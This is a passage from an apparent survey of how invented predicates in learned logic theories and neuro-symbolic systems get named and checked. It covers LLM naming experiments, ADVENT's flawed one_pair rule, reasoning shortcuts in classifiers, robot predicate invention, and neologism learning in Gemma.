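Gentili and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are simple and that the models may have seen similar rules in training. Rules about parents and even numbers appear in many introductions to logic programming, so a model may recognise the whole program without working out what each predicate means. Replacing names with placeholders does little to prevent this. Yu and colleagues found that a model immediately recognised data about poker hands even after they replaced the words for suit and rank with X₁ and X₂.

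To get an example that was not in the literature, Gentili and colleagues had Popper learn which places one can reach by road:

```
inv1(A,B) :- road(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- one_way(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- inv1(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), reachable(C,B).
```

By then GPT-5 had replaced the two older OpenAI models, and four of the six models gave acceptable names, such as "direct connection" and "is connected". But this theory has the same form as the theory of ancestors. Replacing road with father, one_way with mother and reachable with ancestor turns inv1 into inv, so the pattern was not new even if the example was. "Is connected" is also a doubtful name, because most people would assume the connection runs in both directions, which is false for a one-way street.

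The rules about chemical rings came from a real data set on mutagenesis, the capacity of a compound to cause mutations. Gentili and colleagues hid 24 names and reported the suggestions of GPT-4o and o3-mini:

| Original name | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| anthracene | fused aromatic tricycles, non-overlapping | fused aromatic tricyclic system, no bridge |
| benzene | benzene ring | aromatic six-membered ring |
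| carbon_5_aromatic_ring | cyclopentadiene ring | aromatic five-membered ring |
| ring6 | aromatic hexagonal bond pattern | six-membered ring structure |
| no_of_nitros | nitro group count | count nitro groups |

They found it hard to say whether such names are meaningful, left the decision to a domain expert, and called the approach unsuccessful on this data set. They suggested training a model further on the subject or giving it scientific papers. They also noted that the test was unusually hard, because hiding almost every name left very little background knowledge.

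A chemist would object to "cyclopentadiene ring" because cyclopentadiene is not aromatic. But anyone who reads the rules can spot some mistakes. The definition of ring6 requires six atoms joined in a ring and records the type of each bond without restricting it, so a ring with only single bonds satisfies it. "Aromatic" is therefore wrong, and o3-mini's name is better. The name suggested for anthracene, "fused aromatic tricyclic system, no bridge", is harder to assess. A chemist would find it clumsy because it mostly repeats the definition, but someone who has never heard of anthracene may learn more from it than from the correct term.

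The familiar examples thus inflate the results by an unknown amount. The best models named 25 of 26 predicates correctly in the textbook rules, but there is no comparable score for the chemistry.

### When a name changes the theory

A change of label does not affect what a theory predicts, provided that the new label is not already in use. If it is, the change merges two predicates. Suppose that someone followed FalconMamba's example and wrote "ancestor" for both invented predicates in Metagol's theory of great-grandparents:

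```
ggparent(X,Z) :- ancestor(X,Y), ancestor(Y,Z).
ancestor(X,Z) :- ancestor(X,Y), ancestor(Y,Z).
ancestor(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
ancestor(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The last three rules now define ancestor correctly, but ggparent holds for grandparents and for every more distant ancestor as well.

Chan, Li and Bundy (2023), in *An Overview of Using Large Language Models for the Symbol Grounding Task*, faced this problem with ABC, a system that repairs faulty logical theories. One faulty theory states that nobody has two mothers but lists both Camilla and Diana as William's "mum", which implies that Camilla is Diana. ABC repairs this by adding a third argument for the kind of mother and restricting the rule to one of the two kinds. It labels the kinds dummyConst1 and dummyConst2, which a person can recognise as "birth mother" and "stepmother".

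Chan and colleagues automated part of this step. Their program turns the rules that contain a placeholder into a question in English and sends it to a language model. The user can then choose a suggestion, enter a different name or keep the placeholder. The program also points out terms in the theory that closely resemble the suggestions.

In one example, a theory gives Edinburgh and London as capitals of England and Glasgow as the capital of Scotland, and no country may have two capitals. ABC first changes England to a placeholder in the statement about Edinburgh. The natural name for this placeholder is Scotland, but that gives Scotland two capitals. ABC must then repair the theory again, changing "capital of" to a new predicate in the statement about Glasgow. The sensible name for this predicate is "city of". Chan and colleagues therefore recommend running ABC again after each round of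 naming. Anyone who renames a predicate in a learned theory can likewise test the theory on the examples again.

They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on theories made from two public collections of facts, with some of the names hidden. A program rated from 0 to 100 how close each suggested name was in meaning to the original. GPT-4 scored 11 with a minimal question and 27 when the question included related facts from the theory. Adding several rules raised the score to 30, and asking for three suggestions raised it to 37. GPT-3.5 rose from 9 to 20 over the same steps. A good synonym can score too low, but the improvement from adding facts suggests that a naming request should include more of the theory than just the definition.

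The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. To name a placeholder for flying birds, the program prompted GPT-3.5 for an "entity" such that Polly is a "bird of the entity", and it returned "Airplane", "Flying creature like parrot" and "Fish".

### Concept lattices and program libraries

The same problem occurs outside rule learning. Formal concept analysis starts from a table of objects and their attributes and groups the objects into concepts, which it arranges in a lattice with broader concepts above narrower ones. Some concepts have no attribute of their own and arise only where broader ones overlap. In a table that records who is female and who is a parent, the women with children form such a concept. Aranda-Corral, Bundy and colleagues, in *Grounding problem in Formal Concept Analysis by means of Large Language Models*, propose giving a language model the names of the broader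 concepts and the members of the overlap, and asking it for a word, which in this case is "mother". The members help when the broader names are vague, but they can also mislead. If every mother in the table happened to be a queen, the members would fit "queen mother" equally well.

*LILO* (2023) applies the idea to libraries of small programs. A tool called Stitch finds expressions that many programs share and turns each into an unnamed, reusable function. A language model then writes a name and a short description for it. In one example, the model gives the name vowel_regex to an expression that matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. The system can then write "consonant" as "not vowel_regex".

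The names in *LILO* also help the learner, because the language model that writes later programs can read them. The paper reports that the descriptions help the model write those programs. A misleading name could therefore cause errors in later programs. For example, "not vowel_regex" means "consonant" only if every character is a lower-case letter. It also matches digits and spaces, so a later program that relied on the name "consonant" would fail on text that contains them.

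### Naming a predicate while inventing it

ADVENT, the system that Yu and colleagues presented in July 2026, has a language model invent, define and name predicates in one step. Older methods such as those in Metagol and POPPI find a definition first and leave the name open. ADVENT works as follows:

1. It checks whether the background knowledge is sufficient. A rule learner takes 10% of the examples, picks 1% of the positive ones among them, and tries to generalise from each. If it can never do better than restating the example, ADVENT decides that it needs a new predicate.
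2. The language model receives five positive and two negative examples, the available predicates, and the names and definitions of earlier inventions. It proposes one or more predicates, each with a name and a definition in Prolog, a logic programming language.
3. Prolog tests each proposal. If the definition contains an error, the error message goes back to the model. Otherwise Prolog runs it on a sample of examples, and the model sees the results for positive and negative examples side by side. It can revise its proposal, with at most three rounds in all.
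4. ADVENT repeats the check from the first step. If the vocabulary is now sufficient, a standard rule learner called Aleph uses it to find the final rules.

Predicates that lead to a successful rule go into a pool for later tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested ADVENT on nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush, in order of rank. To prevent the models from using prior knowledge of poker, they presented each hand as a train, with cards as carriages, suits as shapes, ranks as load numbers and the kind of hand as the direction of travel. The models identified the data as the puzzle about eastbound and westbound trains and did not recognize the poker hands.

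Aleph alone learned six of the nine concepts when each card had a fixed position, but its theory of one pair needed ten rules, one for every pair of positions. When the cards had no fixed positions, it learned none. The other results are averages over seven language models, with five attempts at each concept, all without fixed positions:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
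| Language model, no verification | 58% |
| Language model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| ADVENT, with Prolog | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool of earlier predicates | 67% |

Aleph scored zero because it could not express "different", and a pair requires two different cards of the same rank. Without that condition, a single card counts as a pair. The language models could use any of Prolog's built-in operations, including those for "different", negation and arithmetic, so the comparison shows the value of a richer vocabulary as well as of inventing predicates. Aleph also cannot invent predicates, so the result does not show how ADVENT compares with Metagol or POPPI, which can.

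The benefit of Prolog is clearer. The model MiMo improved from 31% to 93%, while QwQ-32B dropped from 62% to 49% when it had to rely on its own criticism. In one attempt at one pair, a model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that negative examples also satisfied it, and the model tried ranks instead.

The pool helped most with concepts that build on earlier ones. For example, success on straight flush rose from 63% to 94%. Success on flush, which needs only a shared suit, dropped from 100% to 91%. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to distraction from irrelevant predicates.

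Yu and colleagues also describe the resulting rules as interpretable and one of them as "immediately comprehensible", but they did not ask anyone to read them. The models worked with trains, and Yu and colleagues translated the rules back into poker terms for their readers, so the names in the paper are not quite those the models wrote.

### Checking a name: one pair

The translation matters for the simplest concept in the test. ADVENT learned these rules for one pair:

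```
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :-
    exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2), C1 \= C2,
    rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
```

The sign "\=" means "is different from". Both names look right, and the rules are easy to read. A reader can check the names by writing down what each one implies and then looking for a case where the name and the definition do not match.

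"Has duplicate rank" is a good name for the invented predicate because it means that at least two cards share a rank, which is exactly what the definition requires. In poker, "one pair" means that two cards share a rank and the other three all have different ranks. A hand with three kings and two sevens is a full house, not one pair, but one_pair still holds because two of the kings are different cards with the same rank.

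The rule is also wrong for two pairs, three of a kind and four of a kind. Of the 1,281,072 possible hands that satisfy it, 182,832 (about 14%) are not one pair.

Neither Prolog nor Aleph could have detected the mistake, because the negative examples for each concept came only from lower-ranked hands. The only hands ranked below one pair have no combination at all, so none of them has a duplicate rank. More test data of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake either. A reader checking a name should therefore look first at the kinds of case missing from the negative examples. Other useful cases to check are those where two variables stand for the same individual, the arguments are reversed, or something is absent, such as a childless person in the rule about having only daughters.

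Reasoning about such cases is better than sampling at random. ADVENT's rules for a straight have the same flaw, since they also accept straight flushes and royal flushes. These make up only 40 of the 10,240 hands the rules accept, so someone drawing accepted hands at random would need about 256 on average to find one.

Once a reader has found a counterexample, there are two remedies. If the theory needs the relation that the definition describes, the name should change. Here one_pair could become contains_pair. If the theory needs what the name implies, the definition should change:

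```
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand),
    not has_three_alike(Hand), not has_two_pairs(Hand).
```

This requires defining two more predicates, has_three_alike and has_two_pairs. ADVENT had neither in its pool at that stage, because one pair was the first concept it learned. A third option is to keep the rule and test a hand for the highest-ranked combination first, stopping at the first success. Any hand that reaches the rule for one pair and satisfies it then really is one pair. But the rule would be correct only if the tests run in that order, and a reader who saw the rule on its own could not know this.

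Before changing a definition, the reader also has to check where else the theory uses the predicate. It might seem simpler to repair has_duplicate_rank itself, so that it holds only for exactly one pair. But ADVENT reused that predicate when it learned straights:

```
has_consecutive_ranks(Hand) :-
    min_rank(Hand,Min), max_rank(Hand,Max),
    Max =:= Min + 4, not has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

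Five cards are consecutive if the highest rank is four above the lowest and no rank occurs twice. If one_pair has the narrower meaning of exactly one pair, a hand with three fives, a seven and a nine would wrongly pass as consecutive. The reader should fix the rule for one_pair, then retest the whole theory with the full house among the negative examples.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites ADVENT as evidence that language models make predicate invention much more promising, but argues that they have not solved it. They are very good at proposing names and definitions, but a proposed concept becomes scientifically useful only if it also summarises observations, leads to correct predictions, contributes to explanations and survives experiments. Formal verification can show that a definition is consistent with what the user has stated, but not that it matches anything in nature. A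 reader can fully check a definition of the poker hand "one pair" on paper, using the rules of the game, but counterexamples to a predicate meant to pick out the rings that make a compound cause mutations have to come from a laboratory.

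## Hidden predicates that have no written definition

A latent predicate has no written definition. It is fixed only by a cluster, a matrix or a neural classifier, so a reader can check its name only against examples. When a predicate does have a written definition, a reader who doubts a name such as "has duplicate rank" can look for a hand of cards that fits the name but not the definition, or the reverse.

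Suppose that a neural network supplies inv in the grandparent theory. It compares photographs of two people and answers yes or no, and the only labels in its training data state who is whose grandparent. The theory then has a single rule:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
```

Here inv cannot be unfolded, because nothing in the network's weights can be read as father or mother. The way the rule uses inv still suggests "parent", but that meaning can no longer be safely assumed. John is the father of Harry, who is the father of Sam. Jake is the father of Alice, who is the mother of Ted. Suppose the network links John to Alice, Alice to Sam, Jake to Harry and Harry to Ted. Two steps then lead from John to Sam and from Jake to Ted, and connect no other pair. The rule finds exactly the right grandparents among these six people, although all four links are wrong.

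### Clusters and matrices

Clusters are the simplest latent predicates. Kok and Domingos (2007), in *Statistical Predicate Invention*, treat each cluster as an invented predicate that holds of its members. They point out that one way of grouping people is rarely enough, because someone's technical skills resemble those of her coworkers while her hobbies resemble those of her friends. Their system, MRC, therefore puts each person in several clusters, such as a "work cluster" and a "friendship cluster".

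MRC starts with everything of one type in a single cluster. It then moves, splits and merges clusters as long as this makes the data more probable, with a penalty for each extra cluster, and repeats the process inside the clusters it has found. Whether a fact is likely to be true depends only on the combination of clusters it falls into. If t known facts in a combination are true and f are false, the combination gets the weight

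w = log((t + β) / (f + β)),

where β is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a work cluster and a cluster of skills have 18 true facts and 2 false ones between them. With β = 1 the weight is log(19/3), or about 1.85, which gives any further fact of this kind a probability of 19/22, or about 86%.

Kok and Domingos report that MRC outperformed two earlier methods, one of which allows only a single clustering, on several data sets. They also write that invented predicates make models more comprehensible, but this depends on whether a reader can tell what a cluster's members have in common. One of their data sets lists 85 features of 50 animals. If a cluster contained dolphins, seals and whales, "sea mammal", "swimmer" and "fish-eater" might all fit. Checking whether the cluster also includes penguins would narrow the choice, because penguins swim and eat fish but are not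 mammals. The weights can also help, because they show which features the cluster predicts most strongly.

A matrix can be ambiguous even when the reader can see every number in it. Gentili and colleagues describe an example, r2_abd, which links film genres to languages. Suppose the data contain only two films, both romantic comedies in French. The matrix may link romance to French, comedy to French, or both. All three versions explain the two films perfectly and fit the name "genre_lang". They differ only on films that belong to one genre and not the other, such as a comedy without romance.

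### Classifiers inside a rule

Neural classifiers are the most common source of latent predicates today. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review systems that combine a network with fixed rules. The network reads an image and assigns a probability to each concept, and the rules turn the concepts into a final answer. Their main example is a simplified driving task with two rules:

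```
stop(X) :- pedestrian(X).
stop(X) :- red_light(X).
```

Suppose the network gives red_light a probability of 0.9 and pedestrian a probability of 0.2 for one image. Many of these systems compute the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that lead to it. If the two concepts are independent, the probability that the car should stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

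Here people wrote the rules and chose the names, so both predicates look familiar. But training usually uses labels only for the final answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Nothing forces the network to use red_light for red lights, but Marconato and colleagues warn that people are likely to assume it does, since in ordinary logic programming a predicate means what its programmer intended.

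### Building predicates from familiar parts

One way to keep such predicates checkable is to limit the network to simple properties and build everything else with rules. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, do this for pictures of three-dimensional scenes. A network trained on labelled objects finds each object in a picture and identifies its type, and a depth image gives its position. Their system, NeSy-π, then combines primitive predicates into new ones, as in this example:

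```
blue_sphere(O) :- color(O,blue), shape(O,sphere).
```

Unfolding works here until it reaches color and shape, and anyone can check those two by looking at the picture. More complex patterns are harder to recognise. To describe objects arranged in the form of a check mark, NeSy-π first groups them into lines and then invents this predicate:

```
inv_pred1(G1,G2) :- slope(G1,slope5), slope(G2,slope0).
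```

The reader cannot see the two strokes of a check mark in the rule until they find out which slopes the two labels stand for.

NeSy-π scores each candidate rule C on the positive examples D+ by its average confidence:

μ(C) = (1/|D+|) × Σ r(C,d), summed over all d in D+,

where r(C,d) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that C holds in picture d. A score of 1 means that C is a necessary condition in the data, because it holds in every positive example. This score is not enough by itself. "The picture contains an object" is true of every positive example and is useless for telling them from the negative ones. A second score therefore uses the negative examples. If C holds in none of them, it is a sufficient condition in the data. Sha and colleagues report that NeSy-π outperformed comparable systems without predicate invention on such patterns.

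*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to games. It starts from a record of what a trained neural player did in each situation and tries to explain those actions with rules. Its only physical concepts are distance and direction, each divided into ranges. One candidate predicate holds if two objects are less than 1 metre apart, and the next holds if they are between 1 and 2 metres apart. For each action, EXPIL keeps the predicates with the highest necessity scores. It then joins several rules into a broader predicate. In one example, the new predicate has three rules, one for each of the first three distance ranges between the enemy and the player.

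A reader can easily recognise this as "an enemy is close", and the definition gives the exact limit of 3 metres. Suppose the enemy was in the first range in 50% of the situations where the player jumped, in the second in 30% and in the third in 20%. The three separate predicates then have necessity scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the joint predicate has a score of 1.

Sha and colleagues call the joint predicates "sufficiency predicates", which is confusing because joining rules with "or" brings a predicate closer to a necessary condition for jumping, not a sufficient one. It can only make the predicate hold in more situations, including those where the player did not jump. The scores also describe one player's habits. If the neural player pointlessly jumps whenever a coin is near, "a coin is near" will get a high score even though it is not a good reason to jump.

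### Testing predicates on a robot's experience

Robots need predicates that distance and colour can't easily express, such as "the mug is full". Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, have a foundation model, a large pre-trained AI model, propose them. The robot already has a few skills, such as stacking one object on another, but no description of when each skill works. SkillWrapper begins without any predicates and repeats these steps:

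1. The foundation model suggests sequences of skills. SkillWrapper chooses sequences that should produce both successes and failures, and that combine skills the robot has rarely tried in succession. The robot carries them out and records images before and after each attempt.
2. SkillWrapper looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current predicates can't tell apart. Either it expected both attempts to succeed, or both changed the same predicates in the same way.
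3. The foundation model receives this pair and proposes a predicate that separates the two attempts. If stacking worked once and failed once, the predicate might be "nothing is on top of the lower object".
4. SkillWrapper works out the conditions and effects of each skill again with the new predicate, and compares them with all attempts so far. It keeps the predicate only if it explains them well enough.

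SkillWrapper determines whether a predicate holds in an image by querying the foundation model with the predicate's name, so the name serves as its definition. Changing "holding" to "touching" may therefore change which images satisfy the predicate, whereas renaming inv to parent in a theory with written rules affects no prediction.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. They used 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones that take up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones, for which the right answer is that no plan exists. GPT-5 proposed and evaluated the predicates. The figures are averages over five runs:

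| Method | Easy solved | Hard solved | Impossible recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and conditions written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| The simulator's own predicates, with their true values | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper, without its way of choosing sequences | 76.0% | 24.0% | 80.0% |
| Foundation model plans directly from images | 46.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
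| Foundation model invents predicates in batches | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| SkillWrapper, with random exploration | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The most relevant comparison here is with invention in batches, which used the same foundation model and collected data in the same way, but did not build its predicates around pairs of success and failure. Yang and colleagues write that SkillWrapper outperforms every baseline without privileged knowledge. On the easy problems, however, the version without its way of choosing sequences did just as well. Random exploration scored perfectly on impossible problems, but this means little because it found hardly any plans. On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper recognised 66.7% of the impossible problems and invention in batches recognised 86.7%, though the test included only five such problems and three runs.

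*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, a system that relies less on the foundation model to interpret images. A language model proposes only how each action should change a predicate. For "the hand is empty", picking something up gets −1, putting it down gets +1, and pushing a box gets 0. UniPred then trains a small classifier on recorded demonstrations, without anyone having to label the images. The training penalises the classifier if its output changes during an action marked 0 or fails to change as proposed during the others. If the classifier can't satisfy the proposal, the language model receives a low score and makes another proposal.

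The resulting predicates can have names like P_toy_table_0. When the robot has to clean a table, it can wipe only if P_toy_table_0 is false for every toy. If a reader also sees that picking a toy up from the table makes the predicate false, they can guess that it means "the toy is on the table". The list of effects helps the reader more than images alone, though it doesn't define the predicate.

UniPred's closest competitor, IVNTR, trains classifiers in the same way but searches for the effects without a language model. Both systems had to solve new problems with more objects than in training:

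| Task | Success, UniPred | Success, IVNTR | Learning time, UniPred | Learning time, IVNTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 1,222 s | 5,130 s |
| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 4,104 s | 12,939 s |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 11,779 s | 45,167 s |

The language model therefore mainly saves time. Its proposals were not good enough without testing. When UniPred used only the first set of proposals, the average success rate on new problems in four simulated tasks fell from 94.2% to 25.0%.

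Wang and colleagues also tested UniPred on photographs of real tables, with 20 demonstrations per task. It planned correctly in 92% of new table-cleaning problems and 98% of new problems that involved retrieving objects from clutter. They compared it with Pix2Pred, which asks a vision-language model whether each predicate holds. Given the right predicates, Pix2Pred still solved only 33.3% of the cleaning problems and 18.0% of the retrieval problems. When it was also given some of the right answers about the images, it solved 73.3% and 87.3%. In these tests, reading the images was a larger problem for Pix2Pred than choosing the predicates. However, it used GPT-4o, and newer models may read such images better.

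On the physical robot, a task scored 1 if the first attempt succeeded, 1/2 if the second did and 1/3 if the third did. UniPred averaged 0.78 for cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. A person choosing the actions for the same robot averaged 0.87 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues attribute UniPred's remaining failures mainly to classifier errors in situations unlike those in training.

Passing such tests does not establish what a predicate means. Yang and colleagues prove that once SkillWrapper has dealt with every confusing pair, its model agrees with the outcome of every recorded attempt, even if the foundation model misread some images. Similarly, a classifier for "the hand is empty" could respond to open fingers instead, and it would fit the training data equally well if the fingers are open in the demonstrations exactly when the hand is empty. The two readings give different answers when the robot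 misses an object and closes its fingers on nothing.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong reading of latent predicates that still gives the right final answers. The crossed family links are one example. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) gives a smaller one. The input is two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

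Suppose that one classifier reads both images, one at a time, and that training includes all four pairs. The classifier can treat the two digits in four ways:

| An image of 0 becomes | An image of 1 becomes | Pairs with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

Training excludes the last two, because they make all pairs look the same. It can't exclude the second, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. That reading turns (0,1) into (1,0), whose digits still differ, and (0,0) into (1,1), whose digits are still the same. More pairs would not help, since every pair fits both the correct reading and the swapped one.

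One labelled image is enough to decide between the two readings. If an image is labelled 0, the second reading is wrong about it, and only the first remains. This works only if the classifier processes each image separately. A network that processes both images together could interpret each of the four pairs in two ways, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings. Labelling both digits of one pair would still leave eight.

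The classifier's confidence gives no warning. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and the second image show a 1. If the classifier treats the two as independent, the label 1 has probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For a pair with different digits, this should be 1, which is possible only if one of p and q is 0 and the other is 1. A classifier with p = q = 0.5 reaches only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the classifier toward certainty, even though the data don't determine which digit is which. Two independent probabilities can't express the real uncertainty, because that would require giving (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of one half each and the other two pairs a probability of zero.

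### Why larger tasks need more labels

XOR depends only on whether two digits differ. With three possible digits instead of two, the same test allows 3! = 6 readings, one for each way of rearranging the digits. A labelled image of 0 still leaves two readings, because 1 and 2 could be swapped, so the classifier also needs a labelled image of a second digit. With ten digits there are 10! = 3,628,800 readings, and the classifier needs labelled images of nine different digits.

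The number of labels needed also depends on how the training examples connect the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the classifier may assign any digit to each kind of image, it can get the first sum right in ten ways and the second in six, which gives 60 readings in total. A label for the 4 also determines the 5, but not the 3 or the 2, so two labels are necessary.

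*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses four sums from an earlier benchmark: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine 0 and 1. The other two are still correct if the classifier reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Here one label for a 2, a 3 or a 4 is enough to determine all three, because the last two sums share the 2.

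The paper attributes this kind of shortcut to biased training data, which fits the sums but not XOR or the driving task. If the data for the sums included every pair of digits, n + n = 2n would determine each digit n without labels. In XOR and the driving task, the rule itself gives the same result for different concepts. If a scene contains a pedestrian, a red light or both, the car will stop whichever of these three combinations the network reports for each. That gives 3³ = 27 readings, even if the training data include every kind of scene.

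Checking whether two concepts can be swapped doesn't find every shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and constructs a case where the concepts can change places only in longer cycles. Rock, paper, scissors has the same property. Suppose a classifier is trained on pairs of hands labeled only with which one wins. It can't swap rock and paper, because rock beats scissors and paper doesn't. But it can read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, and still get every result right.

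### How common shortcuts are, and what helps

Marconato and colleagues say that it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications. They cite nine papers in which systems with standard training learned them, mostly on benchmarks. They also note that a shortcut can do harm only when somebody reads the explanation or uses the classifier with other rules. For example, a car may stop for a pedestrian but report a red light as the reason. If its classifier is reused in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

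Labelling some concepts is the most direct remedy. Marconato and colleagues also list several that need fewer labels or none, and small examples show what these can do:

- A second task can break the symmetry. If the XOR classifier also has to predict whether both images show a 1, the reversed reading fails, because it turns two zeros into two ones.
- A second network can try to redraw the image from the concepts. This makes it harder to file pedestrians under red_light, since the drawing would then lack the pedestrian. It doesn't help with XOR, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 1.
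- Prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept, can tie the concepts to particular images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) takes this approach.
- Several networks trained separately can reveal the ambiguity without removing it. If half of them read an image as 0 and half as 1, while all predict the right labels, the concept is not yet fixed.

According to Marconato and colleagues, finding effective remedies that need little labelling is still an open problem. NeSy-π largely avoids the problem by training its object detector on labelled objects, but this requires labelling the objects first.

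### Checking a latent predicate

A reader can't prove that a latent predicate's name is accurate, but can look for mistakes in a sensible order. Here the driving task is the example.

1. **Inspect cases near the boundary.** For EXPIL's "an enemy is close", these are enemies just under and just over 3 metres away. For a classifier, they include images where its confidence is near 0.5. Shortcuts can produce very confident mistakes, so the reader should also look at images where two possible meanings come apart, such as a pedestrian at a green light and an empty crossing at a red one.

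2. **Label a few concepts.** The reader should first work out which readings fit the final answers, and then choose images that distinguish them. One label exposes the reversed digits in XOR, but rare mistakes need far more. If a classifier is right about 20 random images, its error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a classifier with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty.

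3. **Intervene on one predicate and watch the conclusion.** Take the image with a pedestrian at a green light, set red_light to false, and leave pedestrian as the network reported it. The car should still stop. If the decision changes to "go", the network had recorded the pedestrian only as a red light. The choice of image matters, because if the network also reports a pedestrian, the car stops whatever value red_light has. In XOR this test is useless, since changing either digit changes the label under both readings.

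4. **Change the image as well.** If the reader paints out the pedestrian, pedestrian should become false and red_light should keep its value. This tests the network directly, while the previous step also depends on the rule.

Anyone who gives the classifier new rules should repeat these checks. Ordinary cars must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so years of correct stops would be no evidence that the classifier can tell the two apart for an ambulance.

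## Teaching people a new term when no existing word fits

No existing word fits the predicate h, which groups mothers with the children of fathers. Anyone who wants to keep h in a theory needs a new word for it and a way to teach that word.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will often have no existing word for the concepts AI uses. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and that even concepts that look the same usually differ in detail. They give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo may have made it because of a general pattern that people had not thought of.

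A familiar word can hide the difference between a machine's concept and the human one. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather label it "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", so that researchers remember it probably differs from what people call sentiment, in ways nobody has yet worked out.

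They say a good neologism is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table would be so detailed that people would hardly ever use it. The word "thing" is so general that it fits everything and conveys very little. The learner must also be able to learn the concept with help. The predicate h is precise, applies in every family and is easy to learn, yet English speakers have never needed a word for it.

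Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but they argue that it would be too cumbersome to repeat and hard to combine with other words. English has "houseboat" and "courthouse" because "house" is short. This is a good reason to coin words, but it only shows that new words are convenient, and the paper's title claims more than that. Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that machine concepts will converge with ours as models improve, but they expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, who by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do.

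### Teaching new words to a language model

Most of their experiments teach human concepts to a machine, whereas readers of a learned theory need to be taught the machine's concepts. The method adds a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and puts the word in a set of requests, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to make the preferred answers more likely. Gemma therefore behaves exactly as before whenever a request does not contain the word.

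In training, the new word for length replaced "ensure" in requests for an answer of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000. Training favored answers within these limits over answers outside them. On new questions, Gemma never met the limits when the request used "ensure", but often met them when it used the new word.

For the diversity word, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several answers to each question, each meant to differ from the ones before. The preferred answer was the next one in the series, and the rejected answer was the one before it. In the test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within n guesses with probability

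1 − (8/9)ⁿ,

which is 69% for ten guesses and over 99% for forty. Gemma tended to guess 5 or 7, and its chance was only about 20% even after a hundred guesses. A player who never tries any other number can't do better than 2/9, or 22%. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

Hewitt and colleagues meant a third word to teach people one of the machine's concepts. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scored and lowest-scored ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is small, but Gemma's response to a request for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe was informative. It refused to give one, and refusals were often the answers it scored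 lowest.

### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) took this further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by asking the model to describe its new words. They taught a small version of Gemma 3 seven words, using 2,100 training examples for each. One word stood for incorrect answers, and Gemma described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although no training example had explained the word.

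Such a description could be made up, so they tested it with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in a request with the description and measures whether the answers change in the same way. They tested single synonyms and also longer descriptions that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. The last column gives the result when Gemma received, instead of a trained word, a prompt with ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer.

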